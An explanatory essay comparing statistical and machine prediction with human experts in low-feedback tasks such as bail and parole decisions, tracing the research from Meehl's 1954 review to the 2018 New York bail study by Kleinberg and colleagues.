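# When machine prediction overtakes human experts in judgments that give little feedback

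## Why some experts barely outperform novices, and how machines are compared with them

Judges, parole boards and intelligence analysts make predictions as part of their jobs, but they rarely find out whether they were right. A chess player usually learns within the hour that a move was bad, while a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Predictions like the judge's are low-feedback judgment tasks, in which the person judging learns the outcome late, for only some of the cases, or never. Experience adds surprisingly little accuracy in such work. Researchers have compared the people who do it with statistical formulas since at least the 1950s, and with language models in the last few years.

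Much of that research concerns bail. In the United States, a defendant appears before a judge within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. The judge can release them on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand money as security, or refuse release. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) says the decision should depend on whether the defendant endangers the public or will miss court. Judges make this decision millions of times a year, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018).

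Judges, parole boards and probation officers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a person will commit another crime. Many now consult a risk assessment tool, which is a scored questionnaire or statistical model that turns facts about the person into an estimate. Analysts who forecast wars, elections and economic crises face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-term forecasts of this kind for about fifteen years. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that his highly educated specialists predicted political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers.

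If specialists are hardly better than newspaper readers at a task, a machine that has caught up with the readers has almost caught up with the specialists. This suggests that on such tasks, a machine that becomes competent at all passes novices, professionals and the best experts at almost the same time, and then stops improving. The claim that it passes them almost together and the claim that it then stops improving need separate tests.

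One claim is that machines cross the human range quickly. The human range is the span of accuracy on a task from an untrained person to the best human performers, measured on the same cases. Researchers dispute whether it is narrow or wide. The crossing time is the number of years between a machine first matching the bottom of that range and first matching the top. A crossing time of a year or two would support the claim, and one of several decades would refute it. The other claim is that machine accuracy then plateaus, meaning it stops rising although data, models or computing power grow. Either claim can be true without the other. Chess programs kept improving long after one beat the world champion, and a machine could stop improving halfway up the human range.

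### How people learn to judge, and why a bail judge hardly can

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had made his name with experiments on errors of intuition. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt certain. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, with good results.

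Kahneman and Klein's shared account borrows Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue calls up a stored pattern that supplies the answer. Developing this skill requires two conditions. There must be regular links between what a person can observe and what happens next, which Kahneman and Klein call validity, and the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, although at first they could not say how, because there were signs of infection and they had seen enough sick infants to recognize them. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but has no comparable signs to learn, because the current price would already reflect any public information that predicted future prices. Validity does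 not require certainty. Poker, for example, involves a lot of chance, but good players still win over time.

The nature of a person's job is a better guide to whether they have met these conditions than their confidence, because a learned intuition feels no different from a guess. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experienced people in them performed well. Astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts did, while court judges, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists performed poorly.

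The usual terms for how well a setting lets people learn come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. He called a learning environment kind when feedback is plentiful and accurate and links outcomes to the right judgments, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example from 2001 is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. The feedback was prompt but misleading, since it confirmed his predictions every time.

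Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compared the cases a person learns from with the cases that person must later predict. The environment is kind if the two differ only by random noise and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case learning from more cases may not help. For example, if a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, the manager never sees how the others would have worked, and every further hire will also have scored above 10. Even a manager who knows that these cases are missing has no clear way to correct for them.

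Bail judges get incomplete feedback on their decisions. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man who could not pay it, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if she had released him. McKay (2025) describes the case in *Who decides?* and points out that a judge's mistakes become visible only after lenient decisions, never after harsh ones, which may push judges towards harshness. Statisticians call the resulting gap in the records selective labels, and it also affects machines trained on those records.

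Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) note in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that judges may never hear what became of the people they sentence or release on bail. Lin told Yale Scientific, a science magazine, that more often than not, judges never hear of a new offence, and that when they do, the news takes about two years to reach them. The conditions judges set also make outcomes harder to learn from. A cash deposit may bring back a defendant who would otherwise have fled, so an appearance in court is weak evidence that the defendant was low-risk to begin with.

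So judges lack the chance to learn, and validity also looks modest. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes missed court dates as hard for everyone to forecast, including experienced judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down predictions for 960 defendants in the late 1970s, and that these had a correlation of about 0.2 with reoffending twenty years later.

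How far a machine can surpass experts depends on why the experts barely outperform novices. If the available information is too weakly linked to the outcome, the predictability ceiling (the best accuracy any predictor could reach with that information) is low, and a machine should cross the human range quickly and stall just above it. If the information does predict the outcome and people merely lack feedback, a machine trained on a large archive of recorded outcomes has the feedback they never had. It should surpass them and widen its lead with more data.

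Kahneman and Klein judged long-term political forecasting impossible. They attributed the problem to the environment because experts so consistently failed to outperform novices. That inference is weaker than it looks, because experts without usable feedback would fail to outperform novices even if world events followed predictable patterns. Kahneman and Klein's own article describes the feedback on long-term judgments as delayed, sparse and ambiguous.

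Their explanation of why formulas win is more persuasive. When cues are weak, statistical analysis is better than a person at finding them, and a formula then weighs them the same way in every case, while a person does not. But a machine can gain from consistency only once. If that gain accounts for most of the machine's lead, the lead should level off soon afterward.

### Base rates and four measures of a prediction

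"More accurate than a judge" can mean several things, and a predictor can be more accurate in one sense but not in another, as a toy example shows. Suppose 4 of 20 defendants go on to reoffend. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome happens, is then 20%. A flat predictor uses only the base rate and gives everyone a 20% risk. A sorter picks out ten riskier defendants, of whom three reoffend, and gives them a 30% risk. It gives the other ten, of whom one reoffends, a 10% risk. An alarmist sorts the defendants the same way but doubles the sorter's estimates to 60% and 20%.

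| Predictor | Stated risks | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% for all | 80% | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sorter | 30% for ten, 10% for ten | 80% | yes | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Alarmist | 60% for ten, 20% for ten | 60% | no | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, counting any stated risk above 50% as a yes. The flat predictor and the sorter never state a risk above 50%, so both count as answering no for all twenty defendants and are right sixteen times. The alarmist answers yes for ten defendants, three of them correctly, and no for the other ten, nine of them correctly, for a total of twelve correct answers out of twenty.

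Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of the ten people to whom the sorter gave a 30% risk, three reoffended, so the sorter is calibrated. The alarmist gave the same ten people 60%, so it is poorly calibrated. Good calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. The flat predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it gives everyone the same probability, so it can't help decide whom to release. In arguments about fairness, calibration also means that a stated risk should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group of defendants.

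AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the outcome happened above a random case where it did not, with a tie counted as half. Four reoffenders and sixteen others make 64 pairs. The sorter ranks 27 pairs correctly, ties on 30 and ranks 7 incorrectly, for an AUC of (27 + 15) / 64, or 0.66. The flat predictor ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Doubling the predictions leaves their order unchanged, so the alarmist has the same AUC as the sorter.

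The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

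The left-hand term vanishes when the forecaster states the true chance, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates. Lin and colleagues used the rule for this reason to set participants' bonuses in their experiments, though they subtracted the squared gap from one so that higher scores were better. The right-hand term reflects chance, which no skill can remove, and it varies with the questions. Someone who states the base rate for every case scores about 0.10 where the base rate is 11% and about 0.25 where it is 48%, despite having no more insight in the first setting. Published Brier scores for two forecasting systems are therefore not comparable if they come from different sets of questions.

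Accuracy can be misleading when the outcome is uncommon. Among 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom Lin and colleagues examined, 11% were rearrested for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk assessment tool, was right about 89% of the defendants. A rule predicting that nobody will be rearrested for a violent crime is equally accurate, but it misses all of the roughly 110 people who were, so it can't help a judge identify which defendants are more likely to be rearrested.

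Accuracy can also hide progress. When hardly anyone's risk exceeds 50%, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for nearly everyone, so a predictor can get much better at ranking people by risk without becoming more accurate. In the same study, extra facts about each person raised the statistical models' AUC, which measures ranking, but barely changed their accuracy. Anyone looking for a plateau therefore has to check whether accuracy is hiding the machine's gains.

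The participants, recruited online, overestimated risk even after learning the base rate. Immediate feedback after each answer lowered their estimates. Lin and colleagues think it could also lower judges' estimates, but they expect judges' rankings of defendants to be harder to improve.

### Which humans the machine has to beat

"Untrained people" may mean individuals or a pooled crowd, and the two perform differently. Lin and colleagues, repeating a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computed an AUC for each participant and averaged the results. Dressel and Farid had collected only yes-or-no answers, so they ranked defendants by the share of participants who answered yes, which yields the AUC of a crowd. Individual mistakes partly cancel in a crowd, so its score is often higher than that of its average member. If the average layperson has an AUC of 0.60, the crowd 0.70 and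 a machine 0.66, it is correct to report either that the machine beats laypeople or that laypeople beat the machine. The single person is the more natural comparison for bail decisions, which a judge makes alone. A crowd may be the better comparison for forecasts of world events, which often come from pooled opinions.

The typical professional is an inconsistent benchmark, because professionals disagree with each other and with themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges passed sentences about 6% longer after an upset loss by the state university's football team.

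Identifying the best professionals is even harder, because researchers use different standards. Those in Klein's tradition usually ask a professional's colleagues, while those in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare the professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be clearly better than a novice and still perform worse than such a model, so the same person can count as an expert under the first standard but not the second.

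Picking the top performer from the results themselves partly rewards luck. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. A long record on fresh questions is a better test, and forecasting tournaments have produced a group of people with such records, known as superforecasters. Bail judges have no comparable records, since courts do not routinely have them write down a probability and check it later, a practice that Lin and colleagues suggest as a way to make the learning environment kinder. Estimates of how well the best judges predict reoffending are therefore mostly guesswork, and any crossing time measured for this task ends at the typical judge rather than the best one.

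The people and machines being compared also don't always work from the same information. Participants in the reoffending experiments read a short description containing only relevant facts, whereas a judge hears lawyers, reads reports and watches the defendant's demeanour, some of which is informative and some distracting. Structured lists of risk factors tend to improve human judgment, so laypeople may do better in an experiment than they would in a courtroom. But a judge may also know something that no database contains.

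Experts may not be trying only to predict an outcome. A judge passing sentence also weighs remorse, culpability and what the crime deserves, so researchers who score the sentence purely as a prediction will count mercy as an error. Pretrial release depends on a narrower set of considerations, which Ludwig and Mullainathan give as one reason so much recent research on algorithms in criminal justice focuses on it.

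## 1954 to 2000: simple formulas match or beat clinicians

Psychologists first compared professionals with formulas in jobs that plainly required prediction. Doctors judged whether a patient would recover, counsellors whether a student would do well, and prison psychiatrists whether a parole would succeed. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the existing comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He contrasted two ways of predicting from facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the statistical method, someone applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, which doesn't require a computer and gives everyone who uses it on the same facts the same answer.

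Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a study by Ernest Burgess of 1,000 paroles from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many favoured success. When this count predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while the count covered everyone. But Burgess already knew how the paroles had turned out, which may have inflated his count's accuracy.

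Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at Minnesota was a fairer test of the formula, because Sarbin used an equation fitted to an earlier group. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into the equation. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Sarbin measured how well each set of predictions correlated with the students' grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a similar study of 543 students, eleven of fourteen counsellors were less accurate than a two-number equation, and the other three were ahead by margins that chance could explain.

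In 1954, Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified that one as a tie. Meehl was cautious about the result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Only five studies scored clinicians individually, so he could not tell whether clinicians who beat the formulas were consistently better or just lucky.

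### Why a copy of a clinician can beat the original

A formula like Sarbin's needs a record of past outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether anything could improve predictions where no good record exists, as with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to the people who phoned. He proposed building a model of the psychologist. A statistician takes the psychologist's past judgments and finds the weighted sum of the cues (the facts available about each case) that best reproduces them. A weighted sum multiplies each cue by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. The sum then replaces the psychologist's predictions, although it was fitted without any data on the true outcomes.

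It may seem odd that such a copy could be more accurate than the person it imitates. The lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker rewrote in the form Goldberg used, shows how this happens:

*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

To use it, a statistician fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judge's predictions.

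- *r* is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best. It is the highest accuracy that any weighted sum of these cues can reach on these cases.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It is below 1 if the judge rates identical cases differently on different days, or uses the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce.
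- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and so measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judge's predictions. It is positive if the judge notices real patterns that a weighted sum misses.

Suppose that *R*ₑ is 0.6, *G* is 0.9, *R*ₛ is 0.7 and *C* is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38. The model of the judge always gives the same answer to the same case, so its *R*ₛ is 1. It also has no unexplained part, so the right-hand term disappears and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The judge and the model use identical weights, so the judge's inconsistency alone explains the gap. Using the best possible weights instead would add only another 0.06.

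A judge needs a lot of insight to make up for inconsistency. In this example, *C* would have to reach about 0.28 for the judge to match the model.

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg compared their ratings with the diagnoses the patients had received.

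| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

Goldberg's models of individual clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated in 86% of comparisons. When he built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still beat its clinician 72% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues later found that models of bail judges also outperformed the judges they imitated.

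The typical gain was only 0.03, though, far less than in the invented example. Goldberg reports averages of 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ, 0.77 for *R*ₛ and 0.08 for *C*. The gain was small because inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, but the clinician's small amount of extra insight raised it by about 0.05. Poor weights lowered accuracy much more, by about 0.15, the difference between the typical model's 0.31 and the best formula's 0.46.

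Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings also removed much of the inconsistency. The average beat the typical clinician, and modelling the average did not improve on it. But the average still performed much worse than a formula that someone could work out on paper from five scores.

### Crude weights do nearly as well as the best ones

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians apply sensible policies erratically. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing the clinicians' weights with arbitrary ones. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit the outcomes as well as possible, and "improper" otherwise. For each of several prediction tasks, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only the signs in advance so that a higher test score, for example, always counted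 in a student's favour. They also standardized the cues (rescaled them to the same spread) and tried weighting them all equally.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
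| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. The experts' knowledge mattered mainly in picking the cues and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, which undercuts the idea that a model works because it distils an expert's wisdom. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a formula combined them.

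Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, the sums have a correlation of 0.93. Statistically optimal weights also partly fit chance patterns in the cases used to derive them. Dawes estimated that a study needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. Equal weights predicted better in the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 cues, but fitted weights were clearly better in Goldberg's, which had 861 patients and 11 cues.

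Missing feedback can't be the whole reason formulas beat people. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the true value after every attempt. The experimenters set the values with an exact rule, so chance played no part. The participants had the kind of feedback that bail judges lack, but they still did worse than a formula that simply added the three cues, even though the true rule multiplied the cues together in pairs.

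Dawes also gives a formula for the accuracy of an equally weighted sum. If there are *M* standardized cues with an average correlation of *v* with the outcome and *c* with each other, the sum's correlation with the outcome is

*M* · *v* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1) · *c*).

If each cue correlates 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with every other cue, four cues combined correlate 0.47 with the outcome, ten correlate 0.57 and a hundred correlate 0.66. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 however many cues are added, because each new cue mostly repeats information from the others. Accuracy can therefore level off even when each new cue is, on its own, as informative as the earlier ones.

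### What 136 studies add up to

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour that compared formulas with clinicians. Meehl gave the number of studies as 136 in his preface to the 1996 reprint of his book. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear lead in roughly half. In the same preface, Meehl had put the share of studies favouring clinicians at no more than 5%, which is a little too low. The formulas' advantage held regardless of how experienced the clinicians were.

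This literature offers encouraging but incomplete evidence that machines cross the human range quickly. The earliest formulas Meehl could find already matched or beat the professionals. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians' correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, and simple arithmetic on five scores beat them all. But the crossing time can't be measured, because nobody tracked a formula as it improved from the level of untrained people to that of the best clinicians, and many of the studies included no untrained people.

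Perfecting the weights brought only small gains once someone had chosen the right cues, which also gives some support to the idea of a plateau. In Goldberg's data, the best possible weights improved on the five-score formula by only 0.02. But these results cover only weighted sums of a fixed set of cues. A machine might do better with more information, or by using patterns that a weighted sum can't capture. The clinicians' small positive *C* suggests that some such patterns existed.

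Dawes thought the limit on accuracy came mostly from the unpredictability of events. A dean had dismissed the formula for graduate admissions because its predictions had a correlation of only 0.4 with later faculty ratings. The admissions committee's correlation was 0.2, and the dean said that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming something else could predict the rest. An application file doesn't show whether a student will join a research group that falls apart or develop an addiction. This is a good reason to expect a low limit on accuracy, but it doesn't show what the limit is.

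### Objections to the comparisons

Defenders of clinical judgment often said that the researchers had tested the wrong experts. When a university vice-president told Dawes that better judges would surely do better, Dawes answered that critics had had 25 years to produce such judges and had not. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat even the equally weighted sum. Dawes knew of one published case in which people beat models of their own judgments. In that study, 43 bank loan officers had to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the data, the models beat the officers. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was right about 80%, but Dawes pointed to that ratio after the results were in, so its accuracy may be partly luck.

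The clinicians and the formulas did not always have the same information. Goldberg's clinicians never met the patients, and a clinician who relies on interviews might reasonably object to that. But Grove and Meehl note that clinicians often had extra information, and in Sarbin's study the counsellors had everything the clerk had and much more, yet did not predict more accurately. Some other flaws did favour the formulas. Meehl conceded that several studies had tested an equation on the same cases used to set its weights, although in others the weights were guessed, which would have made the formula less accurate.

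Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for departing from a formula. Suppose an equation predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the equation. Broken legs are too rare for any statistician to have included them among the cues.

The argument is sound for a real broken leg, but a clinician has to recognize one reliably. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A clinician who reverses 20 of its answers at random will spoil about 14 correct ones and fix about 6 wrong ones, leaving about 62 correct. The clinician beats the formula only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. The early evidence suggests this is hard. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do worse than the equation, though that result was only borderline significant.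 Staff at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using one of Goldberg's formulas because it made obvious errors, even though, as far as Dawes knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer. Later research on judges who override algorithms examines the same problem.

Decades later, Kleinberg and colleagues made a different complaint, that such comparisons had neglected missing outcomes and wider goals. Burgess's records had selective labels, because they covered only parolees. If the parole board had spotted something reassuring about the parolees that was not in the files, his count might have done much worse on the people who stayed in prison. Dawes pointed out a similar problem in his own field. Only admitted students can receive faculty ratings, which makes any predictor look weaker than it would be among all applicants. His figure for the committee's accuracy also rested on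 only 23 students.

A bail judge's wider goals might include racial equity or a particular concern with violent crime. In 1970, Robert Holt similarly suggested that prediction might matter less to therapists' work than understanding. Dawes replied that understanding someone should bring at least some ability to predict what they will do.

These complaints apply less to Goldberg's study than to most. Every patient in it had a recorded diagnosis, and the clinicians only had to predict it. But the study included only patients with a clear diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about the ambiguous cases where a clinician's judgment might be most useful.

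## 2017 to 2018: the New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues designed their bail study to deal with both problems they saw in the older comparisons, missing outcomes and neglected goals. They circulated it as a working paper in 2017 and published the final article in 2018. Their records covered every arrest in New York City over five years from November 2008, 1,460,462 cases in all. In about half of these, no judge had to decide whether to release the defendant, usually because the police had issued a ticket to appear in court or the case had ended at the first hearing. Of the remaining 758,027 cases, the researchers set aside 203,338 for a final check before publication, used 443,751 to build a model and tested it on the other 110,938.

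Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date, while judges in most states also consider danger to the public. The model therefore predicted only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" in their New York results, so the large crime reductions they report are reductions in missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

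The model used about fifty facts about each defendant, covering age, the current charge and the criminal record, including any earlier missed court dates. It did not use race. Judges had most of the same facts and could also see the defendant. They received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a full-time job or course. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already had some statistical help. That help was modest, since among people arrested for felonies, 7% of those who did well on the checklist missed court, compared with 16% of those who did badly and 11% overall.

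The researchers built the model from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, and gives everyone in the same group the same risk. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. Unlike the weighted sums that Goldberg and Dawes studied, trees can pick up combinations of facts, such as a past missed date that might matter more for a defendant with no other record. Bigger models eventually fit chance patterns, so the researchers repeatedly fitted models of different sizes to four-fifths of the training cases, checked them on the remaining fifth, and kept the size that predicted the unused cases best.

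### Why an AUC of 0.707 does not settle the matter

Among the defendants whom judges released, the model had an AUC of 0.707, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This alone doesn't show that the model could improve on the judges. To do that, it must sort defendants by risk better than the judges do, and the judges never wrote down their predictions. If judges jailed half of all defendants and always picked the riskier half, even an excellent model could not improve on their decisions. If they decided by tossing a coin, a model with an AUC of 0.55 would help.

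The AUC also leaves out everyone in jail. This is the problem of selective labels, which Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate with an invented example. Suppose some young defendants have gang tattoos, which are a strong sign of risk but do not appear in any database. Judges see the tattoos and jail everyone who has one. The records then contain outcomes only for young defendants without tattoos, who mostly behave well. A model trained on these records would rate all young defendants as low risk, and it would look accurate when tested on released defendants. If a court relied on its predictions and released the tattooed defendants too, many more people would miss court than the model had predicted.

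But this problem affects only changes that would release people whom judges had jailed, because the records can't show whether they would have missed court. If a judge released someone, the records show whether that person missed court, so researchers can work out what would have happened if the judge had jailed them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with changes that would only jail more people.

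For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted an average 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court, nearly four times the average rate. That was only slightly below the model's prediction. If the judges had noticed something reassuring about these defendants in the courtroom, the rate should have been much lower. Across all risk levels, released defendants missed court about as often as the model predicted.

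These releases may not have been mistakes. A judge might be so reluctant to jail anyone that a 56% risk doesn't seem high enough to justify it. But a judge like that who ranks people by risk accurately should jail only people who are even riskier. To test this, the researchers had to find out whom judges choose when they jail more people.

### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

In New York, which judge a defendant gets depends largely on chance. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups that had at least five judges. These groups averaged 909 cases each. To check that judges within a group saw similar defendants, the researchers estimated each defendant's risk from their background and compared the estimates across lenient and strict judges. The differences were no bigger than those they got by shuffling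 the judges' labels at random 1,000 times.

They then ranked the judges in each group by how many defendants they released, and split them into fifths. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

If each of these two fifths saw 1,000 similar defendants, the most lenient judges would release 829 and jail 171. The next fifth would release 763, jailing 66 more. If the stricter judges had chosen those 66 by predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. (That group is larger than 6.6% because the lenient judges had already jailed some of the riskiest people.) Only about a third did. The rest came from across the risk range, including defendants with low predicted risk.

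To measure the effect of this, the researchers went back to the 829 defendants whom the lenient judges had released, because they knew how each one had behaved. Jailing the 66 with the highest predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The second fifth of judges did jail 66 more people, but their defendants missed only 9.9% fewer dates than the lenient judges' defendants. Jailing just 28 people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction.

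The 9.9% also overstates the judges' skill, because jailing anyone prevents some missed dates. Jailing 66 of the 829 at random, or 8%, would have cut missed dates by about 8%. The table gives the same comparison for the stricter judges.

| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra people jailed (points) | Cut in missed dates | Cut if chosen at random | Cut if chosen by predicted risk | Extra jailing needed to match the judges (points) |
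|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 8% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 12% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 16% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 27% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

In choosing whom else to jail, the stricter judges did better than random selection, but their results were much closer to random than to the model's. These figures cover only the additional people they jailed. The 171 defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed may have been easier to identify.

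In this test the model started from the lenient judges' decisions, so it would have had help if those judges were unusually good at spotting hidden dangers such as the tattoos. The people they released would then be safer than people with the same records whom stricter judges released. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a new model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released, and used it to predict how the defendants released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had special skill, the model should have underestimated the risk of those defendants. Its predictions were accurate for all four stricter fifths of judges.

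A court could use this result without releasing more people, by warning judges when they are about to release someone with a very high predicted risk. If judges followed every warning, raising the jailing rate by one percentage point would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%.

### Ranking every defendant again

Warnings can only increase the number of people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails them from the highest risk down, and so releases many people whom judges had jailed. They reported in the 2018 article that this rule could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The abstract of the 2017 working paper gave these figures as 24.8% and 42.0%. In the working paper, the rule also did better than each of the 25 judges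 with the most cases.

For the simulation, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They assumed that these defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with the same recorded facts. This assumption is too optimistic if judges make good use of what they see in the courtroom, as in the tattoo example.

Most of the gain doesn't depend on the guess, though, because it comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and the records show how those people behaved. A smaller part comes from releasing low-risk people whom the judges jailed.

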